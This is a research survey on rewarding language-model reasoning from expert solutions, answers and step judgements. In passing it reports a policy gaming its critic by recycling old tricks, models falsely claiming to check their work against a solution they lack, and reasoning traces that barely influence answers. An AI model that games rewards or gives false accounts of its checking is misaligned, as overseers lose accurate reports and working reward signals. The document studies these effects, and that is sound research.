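The full solution did no better than the bare answer, and the model's own trace beat it by more than chance would readily explain. The abstract hints, which described a method without working it out, did far worse than anything else. The test has only 30 problems, with 12 attempts at each, and the researchers trained each student once.

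In another experiment, they gave some teachers the solution to a different problem, or no solution. Qwen3 has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The student never used this mode, but some teachers did.

| Model | Teacher's mode | Teacher's reference | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | Correct solution | 66.7% | 49.2% | 30.6% |
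| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | Solution to another problem | 71.9% | 61.7% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking | Correct solution | 65.3% | 52.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking | None | 63.6% | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking | Correct solution | 56.7% | 48.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking | None | 41.9% | 37.5% | 24.4% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 25.0% on AIME 2024. Training with a teacher in thinking mode that was given no solution raised this to 63.6%, so the student could make nearly all of its progress without a solution. The training may have recovered an ability the model already had in thinking mode.

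The advantage of an irrelevant solution is harder to explain. The prompt that introduced the reference also told the teacher to explore different approaches and not be afraid to backtrack. None of the experiments gave this instruction without a reference, so the instruction may have helped, and the correct solution may have made the teacher overconfident. For Qwen3-4B with a thinking teacher, however, the correct solution added 10 to 15 points. Reference solutions can therefore help, but a student's improvement is not evidence that the reference solution caused it.

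### Knowing the answer is different from finding the mistake

A process reward has to tell good steps from bad ones. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tests whether a teacher that has the solution can do this. Qiu and Agarwal used three sizes of Qwen3 and had two other language models judge the results. The table compares the teacher's success without the solution and with it.

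| Task | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems it had failed 12 times | 2.9% → 40.5% | 1.1% → 64.2% | 0.0% → 58.6% |
| Finishing correctly after a student's error | 48.5% → 74.5% | 66.0% → 88.5% | 63.0% → 88.5% |

The solution clearly made the teacher more capable. Yet when the researchers asked it whether partial solutions were correct so far, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of those that contained an error. The two larger models flagged fewer errors with the solution than without it. A teacher can apparently get past a mistake without detecting it, by switching to the known solution.

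A teacher might still assign low probability to the tokens of an error it can't report. If so, its probabilities should differ more from the student's on wrong attempts than on right ones. In most settings, the size of this difference was almost useless for telling wrong attempts from right ones. The researchers also had the student write four continuations from a point just before an error, and picked the one with the highest probability under the teacher relative to the student. This raised the success rate by 5.7 points for the smallest model and made no clear difference for the other two.

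Qiu and Agarwal found that students trained for 100 steps by a thinking teacher without the solution did better than those whose teacher had it, by 15.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.6 for Qwen3-8B. This contradicts Shrestha and Tessier's result for Qwen3-4B, but that study used different training problems and compared the best checkpoint of each run. After 20 steps, Qiu and Agarwal's students whose teacher had the solution were still one or two points ahead, so the solution may help early in training and do harm later.

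The best evidence that a solution can help comes from a modified training method. It reduces the part of the teacher's signal that is due only to the solution and keeps the target close to what the model would write without the solution. Qiu and Agarwal tested this with both student and teacher in thinking mode, so without the solution the teacher would be identical to the student and have nothing to teach it. After 100 steps, the students scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than before training, whereas students trained with the standard method scored 1.9 to 3.6 points lower.

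### Citing a solution that isn't there

Traces written with a solution in view can also teach a model to depend on the solution. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, taught a 2-billion-parameter model two invented rules about a fictional battery. The model wrote its own training traces for 128 questions, using either a sheet that stated the rules or the sheet plus a worked solution. Xu then trained the model on those traces with the sheet and solution removed. A program wrote the solutions, so they lacked the omissions found in an expert's text.

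On new questions like those in training, both versions of the model scored 87.5%. On questions that required applying a rule twice in a row, the version trained without worked solutions scored 58.3% and the other scored 23.6%. Traces written with a solution were shorter and gave the model less text to learn from, which explains part of the gap. When Xu trained longer on them to compensate, the gap on a separate set of questions was 16.3 points. With a newly generated set of traces, the gap was 6.2 points, which could be due to chance.

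The models trained on solution-guided traces referred to a nonexistent worked solution or sheet in 76% to 85% of their answers, compared with 1% to 6% for the other models. Most of the guided training traces had mentioned the solution, and nearly half had included a statement that a value matched it. A model that copies this habit produces reports of checking its work against a solution it doesn't have. Xu didn't show that these references caused the lower scores. A developer could filter them out, but it would be harder to filter out a step that relies on the solution without mentioning it. In Qiu and Agarwal's audit, only 45.7% of the teacher's newly correct answers to hard problems were self-contained arguments, and a third closely reproduced the solution.

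### Whose reasons does the rewritten trace contain?

The expert's solution to the base-$b$ problem opens with $9b+7 = 9(b+7) - 56$ and doesn't explain the choice of 9. A model asked to explain it already has the 9, so it needs a reason that leads there, and several would work. The table shows three invented reasons and what each would suggest for a similar problem, in which $27_b$ must divide $97_b$ (that is, $2b+7$ must divide $9b+7$).

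| Reason the model might give for the 9 | What it suggests for the similar problem |
|---|---|
| The number starts with a 9, so subtract nine times the divisor. | This leaves $-9b-56$, which still contains $b$ and doesn't help. |
| Nine times the divisor cancels the $b$. | Subtract nine times the divisor from twice the number. This leaves −49, so $2b+7$ is 49 and $b$ is 21. |
| In small cases the quotient keeps growing but stays below 9. | The quotient lies between 3.5 and 4.5, so it is 4 and $b$ is 21. |

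All three reasons lead to the expert's next line and to the right answer, so an answer check would accept any of them. The expert may have had the second or third reason in mind, or none of them, and the solution doesn't show which. The model will write whichever reason is most natural for it, and if that is the first one, the rewritten trace will teach a bad method as if it were the expert's.

A reward inferred from such traces would inherit the choice. Suppose a critic learns to distinguish traces that the model wrote with the expert's solution $s$ in view from traces it wrote without it. At the start of training, the log-ratio score of the best possible critic becomes

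$$R(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Both terms are the model's own probabilities. This largely removes the problem of human style, because the same model wrote both kinds of trace. But the score no longer includes the expert's probabilities either, so the expert affects it only through the text of $s$. If the model gives a reason 30% of the time after reading the solution and 3% of the time before, that reason adds 2.3 to the score, whether or not the expert thought of it.

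This score is also the negative logarithm of the weight in Off-Context GRPO when the hint is the whole solution. If a reason adds 2.3 to the score, that method would cut its credit to a tenth. The same score can mean that the model has learned something from the expert or is working backwards from the answer, and the model's probabilities alone don't show which.

The instructions for rewriting a solution affect how accurate the model is after training. Xu describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues that trained Qwen3-8B on its own reasoning, which it wrote either with or without seeing the correct answer. When the instructions told the model to reach the answer it had seen, its accuracy on MATH problems after training was 16.2 points lower than when it hadn't seen the answer. With neutral instructions and the answer still visible, accuracy was only about one point lower. Careful instructions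 can therefore prevent much of the loss in accuracy, but they can't supply any of the expert's thinking that the solution leaves out.

A word like "clearly" in an expert's solution at least marks where a step is missing. Rewriting the solution removes that mark, so readers can't tell invented steps from the expert's own.

The result could be worse in medicine. A model expanding the physician's note on the grey, sweating patient would explain why a fast pulse and a slight fever justify admission, and could do so persuasively by citing the risk of sepsis. A reward inferred from that explanation would favour reasons that alone would not have led her to admit the patient.

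## Could experts supply something better than a demonstration of reasoning?

Experts can also give a model their conclusions without the reasoning, or judge reasoning that the model has written. A reward based only on conclusions lets the model reason in its own way, but it gives the same score to any reasoning that reaches the same conclusion. Experts who judge the reasoning can score it differently in such cases, but their judgements cost much more and don't account for anything they fail to notice.

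### Comparing only the answers

RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), the method that Cai and colleagues developed, needs only questions and expert answers. The policy writes a trace and an answer. A critic then sees the question and both answers, the policy's and the expert's, but not the trace. After some reasoning of its own, it picks the answer it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model plays both roles and earns these rewards in the two mathematical tasks:

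| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic does best to declare a tie when it gives neither answer at least a 55% chance of being the expert's. Without that option, it would have to guess whenever the answers were equally good, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise. On DeepMath, a collection of varied mathematics problems, removing the tie option lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%.

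The policy also learned to exploit the critic by cycling through old tricks that the critic no longer detected. Half of the critic's training examples therefore come from a store of all the policy's earlier answers. Without this store, accuracy fell to 35.4%.

The table compares RARO with other ways of using the same expert answers. The Countdown results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the others for a 7-billion-parameter one. The last column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

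| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Copying expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Copying expert answers with model-written explanations | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood of the expert's answer as reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Outcome reward | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The "experts" differed between tasks. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown answers, and the DeepMath answers came with the dataset. Only the poems, about 40,000 from the Poetry Foundation's website, were written by human experts in the usual sense. GPT-5 wrote a prompt to match each poem and later judged the results, so the 25% may partly reflect its preferences.

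In the two mathematical tasks, a program could check the answers, and using that check directly gave higher accuracy than RARO. Each training step also took 15% longer with RARO on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and on Countdown RARO needed more steps to reach a similar accuracy. Its advantage is in tasks like poetry, where no such check exists, but training was less stable there, with rewards going up and down. Cai and colleagues warn that the critic may score very different answers highest at different points in training.

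Hiding the trace keeps the expert's skipped steps and habits of explanation out of the comparison. But answers also have a style, so a critic comparing two legal opinions could still recognise the lawyer's by its citation format. A legal opinion also contains its own reasoning, so a developer can't easily separate the lawyer's conclusion from the way the lawyer argued for it.

### The probability of the expert's answer

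Other methods do without a critic. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, have the policy write a trace $z$ and then attach the expert's answer $y^*$ to it. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to this answer:

$$R(x,z) = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

If only one form of the answer counts as right, this is the average outcome reward the trace would receive. Suppose that after a trace on the base-$b$ problem, the policy writes "70" nine times out of ten. An outcome reward would be 1 for those nine samples and 0 for the tenth, whereas this method, VeriFree, gives 0.9 every time. VeriFree's reward therefore has the same average with less random variation.

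The method works less well when an answer has several correct forms. If the expert wrote "8/5" and the policy usually writes "1.6", even a perfect trace gets a low reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, says that VeriFree replaces the false positives of model-based verifiers with the false negatives of exact matching.

When Zhou and colleagues tested VeriFree on MMLU-Pro, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 64.1% in mathematics, but only from 33.5% to 39.7% in health and from 17.3% to 20.0% in law. Training with a separate verifier model gave similar results in all three subjects, so the reward probably wasn't what limited the model's improvement in law. The model may have had too little legal knowledge for better reasoning to help.

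*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. In one example, two three-token answers have probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). Only one unlikely token differs, but the second product is five times the first. The averages are nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the score the answer gets with no reasoning, so that a trace gets no reward for an answer the policy already expected.

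After training with the average-probability reward on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% over seven tests, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based outcome reward and 49.4% for the researchers' reproduction of VeriFree. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain over the rule-based reward was larger (42.3% against 38.5%). According to *Checking the Checkers*, the average-probability reward also matches human judgements of general answers better than either a rule-based or a model-based verifier. It still gives correct paraphrases too little credit.

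Cai and colleagues found that likelihood rewards, which used log probability or perplexity, were the best alternative to RARO on DeepMath but almost useless on Countdown. They suspect the untrained model's probabilities carried too little information. Another possible reason is that a Countdown puzzle can have several solutions, and a trace that finds a different one from GPT-5's may make GPT-5's solution less probable.

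### Expert answers that run to pages

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) applied the same idea to novels. Their policy reads a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters and a short synopsis of the next chapter, then reasons its way to a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the model measures how much the plan lowers the perplexity of the chapter the author wrote, and a reduction of 2% earns the full reward. Before training, plans from the 7-billion-parameter model raised the perplexity slightly on average.

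The training set had 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books. Human readers preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans on almost every criterion, especially in science fiction and fantasy. Their preference is better evidence than a likelihood score because they judged the actual chapters. It shows that long texts by human experts can be used to train a model to produce reasoning that the experts never wrote down, at least when the texts are stories.

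*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang et al., 2025) extended likelihood training to mathematical proofs. Models trained this way assigned higher probability to reference proofs than fine-tuned models did. But a model can get better at predicting an expert's proof without getting better at writing proofs. A proof is also polished reasoning itself, so under this method the model is free to reason in its own way only before it writes the proof.

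Likelihood rewards treat style differently than a critic does. They score every trace for a question against the same expert answer, so the expert's phrasing affects the comparison only if some traces predict it better than others. A trace can do this by describing the expert's habits. Suppose one trace includes the reminder "write *renal fn*", which raises the probability of that abbreviation (treated as one token) from 0.1% to 50%. Another trace works out the dose, which raises the probability of the right number from 20% to 90%. The log-probability rises by 6.2 for the abbreviation and 1.5 for the dose. The plain probabilities rise by 0.5 and 0.7, so a reward that averages them favors the trace that works out the dose, though it still rewards the reminder.

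### Two routes to 70

Suppose two traces solve the base-$b$ problem. The first tries every base from 10 to 60, finds that 21 and 49 work, and adds them. The second subtracts $9(b+7)$, lists the divisors of 56, and gets the same two bases. Both traces end in 70, so an outcome reward gives each of them 1, RARO's critic cannot tell them apart, and the probability of "70" is close to 1 after either. The first trace gives no reason for stopping at 60, but this omission doesn't lower any of the three rewards.

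Other problems can distinguish the two methods. If the larger number is $997_b$, or $9b^2+9b+7$, dividing it by $b+7$ leaves a remainder of 385. The bases that work are then 28, 48, 70 and 378, which add up to 524. A model that tries bases only up to 100 would miss 378 and answer 146. An answer-only reward can therefore favour the better method over many problems, if the worse method fails on some of them. In medicine, the patients for whom a shortcut fails may be rare, and nobody may record the failure.

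A clear benefit of rewarding only the answer is that an expert's dislike of writing wouldn't affect the length of the model's reasoning. Training would favour whichever length most often led this particular model to the right answer.

The model may also stop relying on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut each trace short at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell during training for 19 kinds of puzzle. For 18, it ended close to zero, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote the trace.

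They also had another language model work out the answer from the trace, once with the question in view and once without. If the two answers differ, the trace is too vague to follow without the question. This measure got worse for 17 of the puzzles. Fine-tuning on a small set of good traces beforehand improved both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also improved them, and required no expert traces. Developers can thus encourage a model to use its reasoning and state it explicitly, but the reasoning may still follow a bad method.

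### Rewarding similar steps

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* keeps more of the expert's solution. In this method, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) divide a solution into steps. The policy sees the problem and the expert's steps up to some point, thinks in whatever way it likes, and writes the next step. Only that step earns a reward, which measures how much of its text matches the expert's:

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

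Here $M$ is the length of the matching passages and $T$ is the combined length of the two steps. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a badly formatted response gets −1.

The expert was again a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote solutions to 1,000 hard questions, mostly mathematical. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 24.6% on a set of competition tests. It averaged 16.3% after learning to copy the solutions, 24.5% after training with an outcome reward, and 27.6% after training with the step-by-step reward. Rewarding similarity to the whole solution gave 25.9%, so dividing it into steps helped. The improvement was uneven, though. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the number of problems for which the model's most likely answer was correct rose from two to four, but its average over 32 attempts per problem fell slightly.

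In software engineering, Deng and colleagues used 5,000 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing bugs. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for issuing commands similar to Claude's, and the share of bugs it fixed when shown the right files rose from 5.8% to 14.8%.

Text similarity is a crude measure of whether a step is right. If the expert wrote "b+7 must divide 56", software that compares characters gives the false statement "b+7 must divide 58" a score of 0.94. It gives the equivalent true statement "56 is a multiple of b+7" a score between 0.15 and 0.34, depending on which text comes first. The measure works better for commands, because a command can be written in fewer equivalent ways than a sentence.

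The model also practises only on the expert's partial solutions, so it doesn't learn what to do after its own mistakes. Plain copying has the same weakness. Deng and colleagues add that the method may be less suited to tasks that call for holistic intuition instead of separate steps.

### Asking about the learner's own situation

Robotics has an older remedy for this weakness. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced an algorithm called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). It works in rounds:

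1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, with the expert taking some of the turns in early rounds, and record the situations that come up.
3. Have the expert label each situation with the right action.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and return to step 2.

The expert therefore labels the situations the learner gets into, including those that follow its mistakes. With this kind of training, mistakes grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game, with a human expert steering, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

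With written reasoning, an expert could continue a trace that the policy had begun. Suppose the policy has tried bases 10, 11 and 12, with remainders of 12, 16 and 1, and has written "Very close". The polished solution doesn't help here because it never shows such a position. An expert might write, "A remainder of 1 is no closer than 16. See how it changes for the next few bases."

But the advice is still in the expert's words, so the policy would again be training on off-distribution text. Having the expert judge the policy's steps avoids this, because every token in the trace remains the policy's own. A judgement carries less information, though. If the expert marks "Very close" as unhelpful, the policy isn't shown what to write instead, so a better step has to come from its other attempts.

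### Judging steps that a model wrote

Uesato and colleagues used such judgements early on, asking annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake. Lightman and colleagues collected them on a much larger scale for competition mathematics, and in 2023 released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. To make better use of the labellers' time, the researchers chose many solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

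Researchers in medicine now ask specialists for similar judgements. *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports how four physicians evaluated models' reasoning about chest X-rays. They judged whether each step was relevant to the correct answer and matched the image, whether the reasoning as a whole was complete, and which model reasoned better. The study used these judgements to evaluate the models, but similar ones could train a reward.

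Step labels miss omissions because they apply only to steps the model wrote. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) handles omissions by having experts list the steps a question requires, then scoring the model's explanation by the share of those steps it covers. For routine use, a language model compares the explanation with the experts' list, so experts are needed once per question instead of once per explanation.

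A correct solution may not include every step on such a list. If the required steps for the base-$b$ problem were the subtraction, the divisibility by 56 and the lower limit on $b+7$, a correct solution by the remainder theorem would cover only two of the three. The experts may also forget steps when they write the list, as the surgeons did when they described a procedure.

*FaithMed* (2026) scores each step against a standard for the whole field, the principles of evidence-based medicine. For example, it scores a search step on how well the model searches for evidence, and a step after a search on how well the model appraises and applies the results. The reward compares steps that different attempts took in similar situations. This method needs no expert solution to any particular question, but it may miss what an experienced clinician knows beyond the field's principles. *Checking the Checkers*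 distinguishes errors by the judge from errors in the standard, and points out that a better judge fixes only the first kind.

### What a judgement can settle

Experts' judgements of reasoning traces supply information that their own writing can't, such as whether a 12-step trace and a 4-step one are equally good. Reading also takes effort, so a tired judge may mark the longer trace down, but reading it probably takes less effort than writing it. Step labels can also make step scores less ambiguous, because a reader can say whether a step is a mistake.

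Experts may find it easier to notice that a decision is missing from a model's reasoning than to remember to include it in their own account. A surgeon who leaves a check out of her description might still object when a model proposes to cut without it. This is plausible and fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people are more exacting about other people's arguments than about their own. But an expert judging a model's reasoning can also apply her field's textbook theory to it, so her judgements may repeat the mistakes in her explanations.

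Experts who judge a model's reasoning can't restore information the model never received. The physician who admitted the grey, sweating patient recorded only his pulse and fever. If the model is given only her note, it can't cite his colour in any of its traces, and her best judgement would be that the facts given don't justify admission.

### Agreement, cost and long traces

Uesato and colleagues' annotators often disagreed even on school arithmetic, and specialists may disagree more, since competent clinicians differ about how much evidence a decision needs. In the chest X-ray study, two groups of physicians each evaluated every sample, so their readings can be compared.

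Simple percentages can overstate agreement. If two annotators each flag 5% of steps at random, they agree on about 90% of steps, because both leave most of them unflagged. A useful figure has to correct for chance agreement or count only the steps that at least one annotator flagged.

Specialists' time is expensive. If a physician needs 30 seconds to label each step and charges $200 an hour, labeling a dataset the size of PRM800K would take about 6,700 hours and cost $1.3 million, enough to buy about 1,300 of the $1,000 solutions that Mendes and colleagues describe. Labeling one 200-step trace would cost about $330. Labels also go out of date as the policy changes, which is why DAgger collects new expert labels in every round.

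Small error rates matter more in long traces. If a reader wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, 87% of flawless 200-step traces will contain at least one flag. Backtracking is a further problem if labellers stop at the first mistake, because a model may correct an error three lines later and the labels would not cover the correction. Labellers would also need a rule for failed trials, since trying $b=10$ is a sensible move that leads nowhere.

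Experts can't detect some faults by reading a trace, however carefully they read. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues had to test the model itself to find that, in some puzzles, the trace had almost no influence on the answer. A reader might have approved every step of those traces.

### Choosing what to ask for

The table compares what experts could provide.

| What the expert provides | Where the score or label falls | What it can identify | What it can't identify | Cost in expert time |
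|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written solution | The expert's text, compared with the policy's | How the two differ | Which differences are better reasoning | High for hard problems |
| A final answer | The policy's traces, one score each | Which traces reach the expert's conclusion | Which route to it is sound | Low, and many answers already exist |
| A solution divided into steps | The policy's next step, after the expert's earlier ones | Whether that step resembles the expert's | Whether a different step is as good | As for a written solution |
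| The next step in the policy's trace | The policy's partial traces | What to do after the policy's own mistakes | Why the expert would do it | High, and repeated as the policy changes |
| A judgement of each step | The policy's traces | Which written steps the expert accepts | Unwritten steps, and whether the model used the written ones | High, and repeated as the policy changes |
| A list of required steps | The policy's traces | Which listed steps are missing | Valid alternatives, and steps the expert forgot | Moderate, once per question |

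Developers can combine answers with expert review of reasoning traces. Answers take little enough effort to use on every question, and on hard questions a hint from a reference solution can help the policy reach the answer at all. But answers don't distinguish between traces that reach the same conclusion by different routes, so an hour of an expert's time would add most there. On the base-$b$ problem, a mathematician could compare the trace that stops at 60 with the one that lists the divisors of 56, and ask why the first one stopped.

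## How could one tell whether the inferred reward matches the reasoning the expert intended?

"Intended reasoning" can mean the cause of an expert's conclusion, the expert's justification for it, or the *standard*, meaning what the field requires of anyone who reaches it. These often coincide. A pharmacist may check kidney function because the dose depends on it, give that reason if challenged, and be required by the profession to check. When the three differ, someone has to decide which one the reward should match.

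### Cause, justification and standard

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the facts about the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned those facts.

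The table compares these judges with the physician who admitted the grey, sweating patient. The physician's last two entries and the judges' last entry are presumptions.

| | Judges | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Partly, who the defendant was | The patient looked grey and was sweating |
| Written justification | Precedent and policy | Fast pulse and slight fever |
| Standard | The relevant law | An assessment that includes the patient's appearance |
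| What the expert would want a model to act on | The law | Appearance as well as pulse and fever |

The judges would probably disown the cause of their decisions if someone showed it to them, but the physician would probably want a model to use the cause of hers. A reward should therefore match the considerations that experts would endorse on reflection, rather than always matching the cause or always matching the written justification. Those considerations may not be in the text.

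A written trace is good evidence of the justification, and some evidence of the standard because experts know which reasons their colleagues accept. It is poor evidence of the cause. Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* that one purpose of written judicial reasons is to constrain judges' discretion, which is different from recording how a judge reached a decision.

The judges' sympathy may not be typical. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had 61 federal judges decide a case about a car accident. They found no effect of sympathy, and at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions.

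Comparing a model's decisions with experts' decisions can be a misleading test of its reasoning. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal and found that it followed precedent and ignored sympathy, even when they prompted it to act more like a human judge. The model acted on the kind of consideration the judges had written about, but a developer who checked only whether its decisions matched theirs would have given it a lower score.

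The choice of experts matters too. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), the decisions of 31 federal judges were associated with sympathy but not with the law, while the reverse was true of 91 law students. The two groups also gave different written reasons.

### Useful traces may not be faithful ones

A trace is *useful* if training on it improves a model. It has *fidelity* to the expert if it contains the considerations the expert would want a reasoner to act on. Improvement after training on a set of traces shows that they are useful, but not that they have fidelity.

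An experiment in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* shows that traces can be useful without being meaningful, within limits. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems still answered 82% of test problems correctly when the test problems were no longer than those in training, although none of the traces they wrote was valid. Most of the correct answers were on short problems. On problems longer than any in training, accuracy fell to between 16% and 20%, about the same as always answering zero, while a model trained on the right traces scored between 58% and 83%.

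Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, studied correctness, usefulness and readability together. Each question required two checkable reasoning steps, classifying the question and finding the relevant facts in a passage. A program wrote either a correct trace or one with the wrong category and facts, and always paired it with the correct answer. They trained small models on these traces. The table gives the models' accuracy on final answers.

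| Model and test | Trained on answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO QA | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO QA | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI QA | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
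| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI QA | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces gave better results than incorrect ones in four of the seven rows and worse results in three. They beat training on answers alone only on MARCO, where Llama's gain was just 0.3 points. If correct traces rarely help with these questions, replacing them with incorrect ones loses little, so the result may not extend to problems that need long reasoning.

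The models' own traces were also poor predictors of whether their answers were correct. Bhambri and colleagues report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. For the two small models trained on incorrect traces, they found no significant association between a correct trace and a correct answer using a chi-squared test. They conclude that trace correctness and answer correctness are independent. That conclusion is too strong because one result was fairly close to significance (2.93 against a threshold of 3.84).

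They then recruited 100 people online, in four groups of 25, to rate traces for CoTemp questions. Each group saw one type of trace, attached to the same five questions and answers. Participants rated the traces on several five-point scales, two of which appear below.

| Type of trace | "Helped me understand why the model concluded" this | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw DeepSeek-R1 trace | 3.31 | 4.65 |
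| Summary of that trace | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Correct two-step trace | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The raw traces, which gave most of the models their highest accuracy, got the worst ratings. The two-step traces got the best ratings on almost every scale but were the worst training material. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a companion study with 125 participants, also found that people rated the raw traces least interpretable.

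Length may explain much of this, since the two-step traces were a couple of sentences long and the raw ones were several hundred words. The ratings are also opinions about clarity, and people can find a wrong argument clear. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter measure. Participants judged whether a model's answer was right and gave feedback at the step where they saw an error. The researchers then counted how often this feedback led the model to a correct answer.

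None of the traces in the study by Bhambri and colleagues came from a human expert, and the raters were not specialists. The study is evidence that correctness, usefulness and readability don't always occur together, but it doesn't measure fidelity to an expert's reasoning.

### Predictions that differ

An inferred reward that scores expert traces higher than the policy's may be responding to the experts' style, to correct work in general, or to the considerations the experts intended. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

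| Test | Style | General correctness | Intended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and flawed traces by humans and models | Human traces score higher, even flawed ones | Sound traces score higher, whoever wrote them | The same |
| Two sound traces in the same style, only one with the expert's key consideration | Equal scores | Equal scores | The one with the consideration scores higher |
| Comparison with experts who wrote no training data | Little agreement once style is the same | Agreement about errors only | Agreement about errors and omissions |
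| New problems | Scores follow the style | Sound traces score higher | Scores change when different considerations matter |
| Experts' review of the highest-scoring traces | Polished traces, some of them wrong | Correct traces, some with poor priorities | Traces the experts endorse |
| Training against the reward | More expert-sounding traces that are no better | Fewer errors, but the same omissions | Experts' ratings rise with the reward |

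The second row is necessary because a valid trace can still omit what the expert cared about. In the base-$b$ problem, a trace that tries every base up to 60 and proves that no larger base can work is sound, but an expert may have wanted the model to learn the subtraction.

### Comparing four kinds of trace

For the test in the first row, researchers would collect sound and flawed human traces, and sound and flawed model-written traces, for the same questions. Call the average scores $h_+$, $h_-$, $m_+$ and $m_-$, where $h$ is human, $m$ is model, and the sign shows whether the trace is sound. The effects of validity and authorship are then

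$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_+ - h_-) + (m_+ - m_-)\big], \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_+ - m_+) + (h_- - m_-)\big]$$

In the earlier invented example, the four scores were 60, 55, 0 and −5, so $V$ is 5 and $A$ is 60. Researchers who compared only the model's sound and flawed traces would find the difference of 5 but miss the much larger effect of authorship.

Researchers should publish all four scores because the two averages can also hide a problem. A critic with scores of 10, 0, 5 and 5 detects errors only in human writing and would be useless for training a model, yet its $V$ is again 5 and its $A$ is zero, which looks ideal.

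The human and model-written flawed traces also need similar errors. If the human traces are copies with one number changed and the model-written ones contain the model's natural mistakes, a difference between the groups could come from the type of mistake. Adding a model-reworded version of each human solution would help separate the effect of wording from that of content.

Fanconi and colleagues trained their critic on something close to all four kinds, using corrupted expert traces as the flawed human ones. However, they report scores only for correct and incorrect traces. For GSM8K, where humans wrote the solutions, they could probably calculate the four averages from their existing data.

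The nearest published experiments test language models that grade work when prompted, not rewards inferred from experts:

- *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares essays of equal quality. Human markers gave human-written and AI-written essays almost the same average mark (66.2 and 66.4), but AI markers gave the AI-written ones lower marks in nearly all conditions.
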